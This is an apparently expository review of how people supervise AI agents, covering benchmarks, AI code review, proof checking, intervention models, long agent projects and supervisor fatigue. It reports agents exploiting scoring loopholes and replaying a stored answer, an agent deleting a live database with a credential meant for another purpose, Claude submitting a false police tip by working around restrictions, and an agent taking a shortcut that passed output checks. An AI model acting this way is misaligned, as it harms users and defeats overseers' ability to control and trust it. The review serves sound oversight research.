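The two studies seem to disagree about how good agents are. TasteVal's best model beats the experts, while Li and colleagues conclude that agents are "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers". Most of this disagreement comes from when the models were tested. Li and colleagues finished testing in early July 2026, and their best model was Opus 4.7, which is only half as efficient as the experts in TasteVal. They also compared the agents with an expert's reference solution rather than with people working under the same limits.

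Their findings on feedback are harder to reconcile. Most models in the 36-task study scored well on feedback control, but TasteVal's transcripts show a strong model accepting results that might be noise. This is probably because feedback control measures whether an agent keeps its best score, not whether that score was luck. Anyone supervising such an agent should therefore ask for a repeat run before building on a surprising improvement.

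Cheating is another difference. Of the 252 best solutions in the 36-task study, 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. In a separate test of whether agents can apply lessons from earlier tasks, Gemini stored an answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, but they had designed the tasks and instructions to prevent it, and other AI models monitored the experiments.

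Both studies found little originality. Li and colleagues counted three novel approaches among the 252 solutions, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in 540. The experts' submissions contained none either, so these results are not evidence that people plan more inventively on such tasks.

### Reviewing code

The best evidence on checking comes from code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the faulty change was merged, and people had found the other half afterwards. AI reviewers then examined the original changes without being told that there was a bug. The best one, built on Claude Opus 5, identified 72% of the bugs in its top five comments. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had identified 48%.

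The best reviewer found 80% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64% of those they had missed. Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of each, so the benchmark doesn't show what share of bugs people normally catch. But if that share is h, and these bugs are typical, the AI reviewer would catch

0.80h + 0.64(1 − h)

The AI reviewer alone would catch more bugs than people do, unless people catch over 76% of them. If people catch half, the AI reviewer alone would catch 72%, and people and the AI reviewer together would catch 82%.

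The calculation leaves out false alarms, which the benchmark doesn't count, and bugs that nobody has reported. It also holds only if people review as carefully as before. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

AI reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. On another 800 tasks from one large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs depended on code elsewhere.

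Anthropic reports a lower figure from its own code. In a retrospective analysis, automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result supports adding an AI reviewer much more than it supports removing the human one. About two thirds of the bugs would still have reached users, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bugs it examined or how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

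AI reviewers do far worse when there is no clear definition of an error. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) counted all the issues human reviewers had raised, not only confirmed bugs, and no model found more than 31% of them. The models were older, which probably explains part of the gap. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to files of standing instructions for agents. Three AI reviewers found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns people had raised, such as whether a rule was true, up to date or needed. One rule, for example, was to use a version of a programming language that didn't exist yet.

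Those three used their products' standard review functions, so more specific instructions might help. People often neglect these files too, and 72% of the changes received no substantive review from anyone. This is worrying because a bad standing instruction affects every later run.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. According to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accept 45% of pull requests reviewed only by an AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The difference is weak evidence about review quality, because people probably choose to review the changes they already want.

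### What a proof checker leaves to people

In mathematics, a program can do nearly all the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. People have to trust only a small part of the program, and they can know that a proof of 100,000 lines is valid without reading it.

But the checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. A person still has to read the statement, every definition it relies on and any assumptions added along the way. This takes expertise, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

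Some mistakes in a formal statement are easy to notice because they make the statement impossible to prove. If someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false and has no correct proof. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example, any conclusion follows from them.

The same problem arises when people use proof checkers on software. Suppose the developer in the database example had asked for a proof that every payment in the new database belongs to an existing customer. Deleting the 312 payments would have made that statement true, and the checker would have accepted the proof. To prevent this, she would also have needed to require that every old payment appear in the new database. Proof checkers therefore move much of the human work from checking to planning, where the person has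 to define exactly what counts as success.

### Interrupting an agent before it acts

Errors often become visible too late for an interruption to help. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed agent runs. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7. Recovery became impossible around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

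Zhao and colleagues built HiSentinel, a small language model that examines each action before a coding agent carries it out. It can allow the action, block it and suggest a correction, or pause the run to ask a person for information or permission.

HiSentinel was trained on judgments made largely with hindsight. GPT-5.5 labelled 6,923 decision points from recorded runs, mostly knowing what happened next. Human reviewers then rejected a quarter of the interventions GPT-5.5 had proposed, often because the agent was already correcting itself. A larger teacher model learned to judge actions from both the earlier record and the outcome. HiSentinel learned from the labels and the teacher's judgments, but saw only what was known before each action, as it would in use.

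The larger version of HiSentinel, with 1.7 billion parameters, raised the share of tasks solved for all three agents:

| Coding agent | Standard tasks: alone | Standard tasks: with HiSentinel | Tasks with missing details: alone | Tasks with missing details: with HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

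The test used 50 standard tasks and 100 with missing details. With HiSentinel, Qwen3-Coder completed eight more of the standard tasks but failed one it had completed without it. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three agents, had a net gain of only three tasks in each set, which could easily be luck. It is unknown whether HiSentinel would help the best agents of late 2026.

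It intervened 242 times while Qwen3-Coder worked on 50 standard tasks. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Another system, which gave feedback every five steps, intervened 284 times, but only three of its interventions were helpful and it spoiled six tasks.

HiSentinel's many neutral interventions may not be a flaw. A version trained without the teacher raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions, and it solved 34% of the tasks, compared with 44% for the version trained with the teacher. An agent can often ignore a mistaken warning, so the threshold for intervening should be low under Horvitz's rule.

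Zhao and colleagues didn't compare HiSentinel with human supervisors, so the results don't show which interrupts better. Another language model played the user who answered HiSentinel's questions. That model had the full task description and answered whenever the description contained the answer, whereas a real user may be away or may not know.

HiSentinel also has a narrower goal than a supervisor. It learned to intervene when an action threatened to stop the task from being completed, not whenever an action could do harm. Deleting the 312 payments would have helped the agent complete the task as the failing rule defined it, so HiSentinel might well have allowed the deletion. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks for dangerous actions instead, but to catch this deletion it too would need information that the accountants wanted the payments.

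Models also have to decide when to abandon their own work. In TasteVal, the experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and 3% for Fable 5.1. Fable tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, which makes it harder to drop a single bad idea. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down a predicted result and a stopping condition in advance. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no change or a decline.

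A simple reminder can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues had a model develop extra rules for an agent, including one that prompted it after every five saved versions to consider whether progress had stalled. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its program in a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The rules raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop them and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, but brought no clear gain on other types of task.

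## Records of single long projects

TasteVal gave each attempt at most five days, and most experiments with human supervisors last less than an hour. Some teams have run agents for weeks and published records of what people did during that time. These records can show problems that take weeks to develop, although each covers a single project and usually comes from the people who ran it.

### Nine recorded interventions in ten weeks

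*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a project at University College Dublin in which one agent did all the day-to-day research for about ten weeks. The agent had to improve a neural network for classifying images. Most networks of this type compare parts of an image with each other, but this one could only compare channels, the separate features that the network extracts from the whole image.

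The agent proposed one change at a time, edited the settings or code, trained the network and kept the change only if accuracy improved. It tested about 100 ideas and used roughly 2,400 hours of GPU time. On the easiest set of images, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The agent's first idea accounted for four fifths of that gain.

Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions:

| When | What people did | Their label |
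|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Set the question, limits, computing budget and working procedure | Research brief |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking on it | Reliability repair |
| Between phases 1 and 1b | Gave access to research papers, required a source for each idea, allowed code changes | Tool-surface expansion |
| Between phases 1b and 2 | Set a harder dataset and a larger network, told the agent to re-tune its settings | Scale transition |
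| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau, asked for structural changes | Research-direction nudge |
| During phase 2 | Made the agent reread its whole log each session and keep a summary | Memory discipline |
| Between phases 2 and 3 | Required bold ideas, listed five example directions | Novelty discipline |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to a much larger set of images | Benchmark transition |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project | Programme closure |

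They call all nine strategic and say people never made tactical decisions, such as which idea to test, what code to write or how to interpret a result. But two of the nine, the reliability repair and the memory rule, are technical fixes.

The table also omits three fixes that people made. An appendix describes six kinds of failure, of which the agent fixed one and people fixed the other five. In the three omitted cases, people wrote a small program to stop the agent from mistaking queued jobs for running ones, cut down what it had to reread after it hit the model provider's usage limits, and blocked it from training networks on the cluster's login computer, which the written instructions already prohibited.

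The biggest omission is the one to two hours a day that people spent during active phases watching for failures and "unblocking" the agent. If the active phases filled all ten weeks and people did this only on weekdays, they spent 50 to 100 hours in total, or half an hour to an hour for each idea the agent tested.

People also came close to choosing the agent's ideas. Before phase 3 they listed five directions, and the agent tried adaptations of all five, including some it had never proposed without prompting. The phase's best result, a simplified form of channel attention, came from one of the five. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the list shaped the agent's direction. Their claim holds up only in a narrower form, since people apparently did not write the agent's code, pick its individual experiments or interpret its results.

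### When the agent stopped making progress

People's interventions helped most when the agent was stuck. In phase 1, nine of the agent's first 13 ideas improved the network, but only six of the next 29 did, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept working in the same way until people gave it access to research papers. The share of ideas that changed the code then rose from 5% to 76%, and by the end of phase 1b the network's error rate had fallen from 4.9% to 3.4%.

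At the same time, people changed the brief to allow changes to the code and require a source for every idea. They may therefore have partly caused the plateau themselves, if the agent had been adjusting settings because it thought the original brief asked for that.

In phase 3 the agent noticed that it was stuck and wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family," but then it proposed another variation on the same design. Automatic reminders worked better for Li and colleagues, but in Dublin people eventually had to end the phase.

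The original procedure probably mattered more than any later intervention. The agent kept a change only if it immediately beat the current best, so it could not combine two ideas that worked only together or return to an earlier design. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow was at least as important as the agent's ability. This is a plausible hypothesis, but one run with no comparison cannot confirm it. If it is correct, the research brief may have mattered more than the other eight entries.

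### One-time fixes and recurring oversight

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a stricter log in *MatHarness*. Their system, from the company Prentis AI, spent about two weeks studying copper-zinc catalysts, which the chemical industry uses to make methanol. It investigated how molecules on the catalyst's surface affect whether zinc atoms sit at the surface or below it. People could approve or reject a proposal or write guidance, but they could not edit files or steer the agents outside the log.

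Fei and colleagues divide the total number of human interventions, H, into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap counts one-time work that makes the system more capable, such as correcting a technical fault and saving the correction as a reusable skill. H_run counts the oversight that every new project needs. They itemise 16 interventions but do not total the two parts. Sorted by their descriptions, the counts are:

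| Type of intervention | H_cap | H_run |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the research question | | 1 |
| Changing the goal | | 2 |
| Approving a decision or settling a problem that the system raised | | 9 |
| Correcting a technical fault | 3 | |
| Imposing a rule about method | 1 | |
| Total | 4 | 12 |

The distinction is useful because a fault that people fix once is much cheaper than one that returns every week. Fei and colleagues expect the one-time part to shrink toward zero over later projects. But if n similar projects share the four fixes and each needs the other 12 interventions, the average per project is

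12 + 4/n

The average number of interventions per project is 16 for one project, 14 for two and 12.4 for ten. Reusing the fixes can therefore save at most a quarter of the interventions. Going below 12 would require a system that people trust to make more decisions.

Even that saving is uncertain. None of the four problems came back, but there was only one run, and a new material or computer could bring new ones. The rule about method discarded any result whose effect exceeded a set size, because such results usually meant that the simulated surface had rearranged itself. A threshold that suits copper and zinc may not suit another alloy. One of the nine approvals could count as a one-time fix, though, because it made a technical setting compulsory from then on.

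Eight of the 12 recurring interventions were mainly planning, such as choosing a proposal, allocating computing time or extending the study. The other four were decisions about which methods or results to accept. Fei and colleagues also had a category for a person stopping or redirecting the research, but recorded no cases.

An AI auditor and a person both helped check one claim in the draft paper. The claim was that formate, a molecule that forms on the way to methanol, draws zinc to the surface on one crystal face and pushes it down on another. The auditor noticed that the two calculations also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. The person approved moving computing time from a less important calculation to a fair comparison. The comparison showed that sparse formate draws zinc up on both faces, and the final manuscript omitted the original claim.

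Fei and colleagues counted every approval in their total of sixteen interventions in two weeks, while Safdar and Saadeldin left their daily monitoring out of their total of nine in ten weeks. The higher rate in the first project therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was supervised more closely.

Even this log leaves it unclear who deserves credit for some changes. The project's goal widened from the effects of different molecules to the combined effects of molecules and crystal faces. Fei and colleagues count this as human steering, but elsewhere they present it as a change that MatHarness made in response to its results. They also credit MatHarness with diagnosing a calculation that kept restarting, although the fix is one of the three human corrections. The system may have proposed these changes and people approved them, or people may have suggested them and the system worked out the details.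 The system would have been considerably more autonomous in the first case.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been a goal of mathematicians for two decades. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. The difficult part was filling in every step and proving the many earlier results that the proof relies on.

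The agents did most of the planning within that strategy. They divided theorems into smaller statements on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of which statements depend on which. An agent could look up a statement that was ready to prove and work on it separately from the others. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, says people and agents can work on the same project in parallel. In this run, however, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem and otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. One instruction from Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the run, was to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

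Earlier, in the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, so the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built. This was the most important human decision, and in the MatHarness study's terms it was a one-time fix. The 11 days exclude the time spent building the platform and at least some of the work on the failed attempts.

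Agents also did most of the checking during the run. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which prevented wasted work on false ones. But on the last day, an agent approved a false statement after reasoning about a case it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. The agents were also poor at estimating time. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

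People concentrated on the final result. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, a team member asked in the chat whether it was fully formalised. An agent replied that the proof still needed an independent check, because the platform had tested each statement separately. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and later built them as a single project. Two outside programs then checked the proof, and one confirmed that the final statement matched the standard version.

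The agents produced about six billion tokens. At the speed that Wilmers and colleagues assumed, reading them all would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. Nobody had to do this, because Lean checks proofs automatically.

Anthropic published only some of the human instructions, and Claude chose most of the published excerpts of its reasoning. The evidence about how much people steered the agents is therefore weaker than in the MatHarness study, although the proof is beyond reasonable doubt.

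### The same proof without steering

Anthropic later repeated the proof without a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first team. The 1,000 agents had no access to Prove2Me and coordinated through an ordinary shared database. One agent assigned work to the other 999.

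Much of the high-level decomposition was done before these agents began, however. Their instructions contained the final theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results that the first team had already proved. The run is good evidence that agents can carry out a detailed plan without steering, but weaker evidence that they could have found the milestones themselves.

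Software also took over some of the supervision. It sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to continue. A classifier checked every command and file edit in advance, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. People had to design all of this before the run. They also had to give each agent its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier 100-agent runs on a shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

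### The enormous theorem in 24 days

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line version that the proof assistant Lean could check.

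People seem to have been more involved in the classification project than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work. The list doesn't show how much time they spent, since some may have worked on the project only briefly, or mainly on the software.

It is less clear who divided the work. Cureton and colleagues publish "the initial blueprint we gave the agents", a map of the theorem and the results it depends on. But 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, credits Axiom's AI system with splitting the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Both accounts could be right if people prepared an outline and the system filled it in, or if people used AI to write the blueprint.

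The clearest case of people stepping in came when the published mathematics turned out to be wrong. The agents were following the original proof, but its argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem did not work. According to 虎嗅网, the argument relied on a 1986 claim that has a counterexample. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, helped find another route using ideas Solomon had published in 1976.

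As with the time zones in the database example, nobody knew the plan had a gap until the work reached it. Lean could show that a step was missing, but someone still had to decide how to replace it. That took a new theorem and experts who knew literature half a century old.

### A disputed discovery

It can be hard to establish afterwards how much people steered a project, even when everyone agrees on the result. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

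CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

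Anthropic says the Copenhagen conversations could not have influenced the result. The company said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

That reply addresses copying more directly than steering. Even if no information came from Copenhagen, Anthropic's own biologists could have suggested where to look or picked this result out of many. But the similarity does not prove that anyone steered the agents, because two groups searching the same public databases for the same kind of system could easily find the same thing.

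To judge how much people contributed, outsiders would need the original instructions, any earlier searches that shaped them, and the full list of candidates from which people or agents chose this one. A count of interventions would not be enough, because a person could have determined the outcome with one sentence in the instructions, even though the agents had up to 20,000 hours of combined running time. A log of the run would then show no interventions.

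### Two failures

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident publicly. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem and tried to solve it by deleting stored data. It had found a credential that was meant for another purpose but also allowed it to delete the live data.

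The failure was mainly in planning. More frequent checks would not have prevented it, just as they would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting a database in 2025. The agent needed narrower access, or a rule outside its control that required approval for deletions. A backup the agent could not reach would have limited the damage if both safeguards failed.

The other failure did much less damage but went unnoticed for far longer. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which covers actions Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

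The website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the cases as minimal. But detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (The Business Times).

People checked the logs too late. A test of an AI system produces a score, which people can read without looking at what the system did to get it. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap among developers, many of whom review an agent's code carefully but not its actions. The planning was also at fault, because the tests gave Claude access to the live internet. Anthropic has since suspended that access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the risk more reliably than asking people to read the logs sooner.

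In both incidents, the agent also failed to stop and ask, but limiting access works even when an agent misjudges the situation.

### Selection and self-reporting

Teams rarely write up a long project that failed in an ordinary way. The Fermat proof followed several unsuccessful attempts, and the 1,000-agent run followed many 100-agent runs that had to stop or restart. Anthropic mentions these earlier efforts, but other teams may not mention theirs. If similar projects needed 16 interventions on average, and the number varied only by chance, the project with the fewest interventions out of ten would need about 10. If its team published only that project, readers would think agents needed much less help than they usually do.

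Incident reports have the opposite bias, because the press covers a deleted database but not the thousands of uneventful sessions. The PocketOS incident shows that a routine task can end with the loss of live data, but not how often this happens.

Self-reporting is also a problem because the people who count the interventions usually decide what counts as one. A team may want to show how independent its agent is, which gives it a reason to leave out daily monitoring, preparation or a helpful list of ideas, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Most of the teams in these projects also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic, Axiom and Prentis AI all develop the systems they describe. The incentives are different after an accident, when a customer may emphasise what the agent did and the agent's developer may emphasise the access the agent had.

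Case records are still good evidence of what can happen and why. The Fermat run shows that a project of that size can be done without people writing the mathematics. In the Dublin project, the agent kept making small changes for weeks after they had stopped helping, which a 40-hour test could easily miss. Causes are harder to separate in a single run, though, because people often change several things at once, as when they gave the Dublin agent both research papers and new instructions.

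The amount of detail in a record also affects how independent an agent appears. Fei and colleagues listed every intervention and described the run at length. Without that detail, outsiders could not see that MatHarness and its supervisors shared the credit for some decisions. A vaguer account would have looked more consistent and made the system seem more autonomous.

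## Fatigue, overtrust and loss of skill among supervisors

During the Dublin project's active phases, the people who ran it spent one to two hours a day watching for failures. They published nothing showing whether they watched as well in the tenth week as in the first. Research on older machines gives some reason to doubt that they did, because people tire of watching, come to trust a machine that is usually right, and lose practice at the work they have to judge. Researchers have tested how readily people approve an agent's harmful actions, but have hardly begun to test whether supervisors lose skill.

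### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has only watched an automatic plant for years may handle the controls like a beginner and struggle to recall how the plant behaves. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process, which people who ran plants by hand used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal despite having had little practice.

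Watching is no easier, because people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. They need an alarm to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond anyone's control. Operators also have to judge whether the machine's decisions are right, even though the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

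Bainbridge argued that the first automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but that later operators would lack that experience. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. A later reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

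Lacking an up-to-date picture does less harm with agents, because a developer can usually pause a coding agent and read its log, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. But the loss of practice may matter just as much, because agents now do the work developers used to learn from. Juniors also make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's hires than they did in early 2025, so fewer people there are starting to build that experience.

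### Attention and automation bias

Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She cites research that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 on people watching for rare signals. Her claim is a little too strong, because people in such studies miss more signals as time passes but still notice some.

Supervisors can also trust a system too much. Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automatic system too little, and automation bias when they follow its advice, or take its silence to mean nothing is wrong, instead of looking at the evidence themselves. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention, and that it can affect experts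 too.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in a 1993 experiment with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. Participants who only watched the gauges caught nearly all of them in both cases.

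A developer who does other work while a consistent agent runs is in much the same position as the participants with constant automation. Under the rule for checking intervals, if each check has a 33% chance of catching an error, the error spoils about three and a half times as much work as it would if each check had an 82% chance. These percentages won't apply to agents, because reading a gauge is much simpler than reading an agent's log.

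### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests, which writers on agents call approval fatigue. The often-quoted 93% approval rate doesn't prove that this happens, since most requests are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals don't necessarily show growing trust in the agent, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving. Refusing a request can also achieve little, because agents generally look for another way to do the same thing.

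In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided through permission prompts approved 96 of 238 proposed actions that went beyond the agent's task, or 40%. The result doesn't show why they approved them. Some may have been tired of prompts, while others may have read the request and not recognised the problem.

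The wording of prompts makes the second explanation plausible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

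In 80 of the 290 reports (28%), the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. For comparison, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with every permission check switched off. The two figures cover different products and periods, but they are close enough that the reports are no evidence that automatic approval makes damage more likely.

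Some developers review code carefully but approve an agent's actions without close review. Fatigue doesn't fully explain this either, because they clearly have some attention to spare. They may consider the actions less important.

### The claim that oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, extends Bainbridge's argument to agents. Users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time they also get worse at the thinking that good supervision requires, because they do less of it.

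Only part of the evidence comes from people who supervise agents. Developers have described feeling "cognitively distant" from the code they review, and others have complained in online posts that approving an agent's work is stultifying. These accounts are good evidence of how the work feels. The evidence for declining ability comes mostly from elsewhere, including aviation, studies of chatbot users and an experiment that recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it compares the same supervisors' abilities before and after months of work with agents, as the paper's central claim would require.

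Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and such summaries make careless approval even more likely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk and reports no case in which researchers observed all of it.

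The proposed remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users write down their own view before they see the agent's; the agent can't take a major step until they verify something |
| Choice of decisions | Users approve only what needs judgment, and review related changes together |
| Monitoring of supervisors | Managers plant errors, or look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same |
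| Training | Supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload | Supervisors take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Roles | Reviewers know the subject and gain nothing from approving |

Breaks, rotation and practice without AI follow directly from Bainbridge's argument and carry little risk. Friction is more doubtful. The paper suggests asking users what assumption their approval depends on, but when Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tried a similar prompt on people reviewing plans, it made no significant difference compared with no prompt. Planted errors test attention directly, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. The paper acknowledges that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance.

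It also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions during a run they can barely follow. The difference is real, but people could still adapt. The developers Park and colleagues studied already write hooks that run a test after every edit, so they no longer depend on noticing each fault themselves.

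### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

Samir Passi, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), a field study for the research institute Data & Society, so the two are not fully independent. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. The team runs each task under fixed conditions and then examines the results, logs and failures. Science suits such a study because researchers have to justify both their results and how they reached them.

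Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge is understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation is seeing, and being able to interpret, its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- Control is being able to limit its tools, data and permitted actions.
- Intervention is stepping in early enough to stop, redirect or undo its work.

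Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. But builders of the systems observed had concentrated on intervention and some forms of control, probably in part because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of a run.

The laboratory's experience also shows the limits of three common ways to supervise. One is to audit a run afterwards. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It used a single fly instead. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. The team found the shortcut by reviewing the agent's procedure. Running the same code on a second group of flies would probably have exposed it too.

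Auditing every run this way takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

Live monitoring can catch an error before more work depends on it, but the supervisor has to interpret the log while it is still changing. Watching for a few important signs helps. A researcher at the laboratory checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But some errors leave such a plot looking normal. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent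 that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame.

The third approach is to steer the agent with instructions and limits before it starts. An agent given too little guidance has to guess at the method, but writing too much takes so long that delegating the task is no longer worthwhile. For the laboratory, detailed instructions could also reveal the method that the test was supposed to measure.

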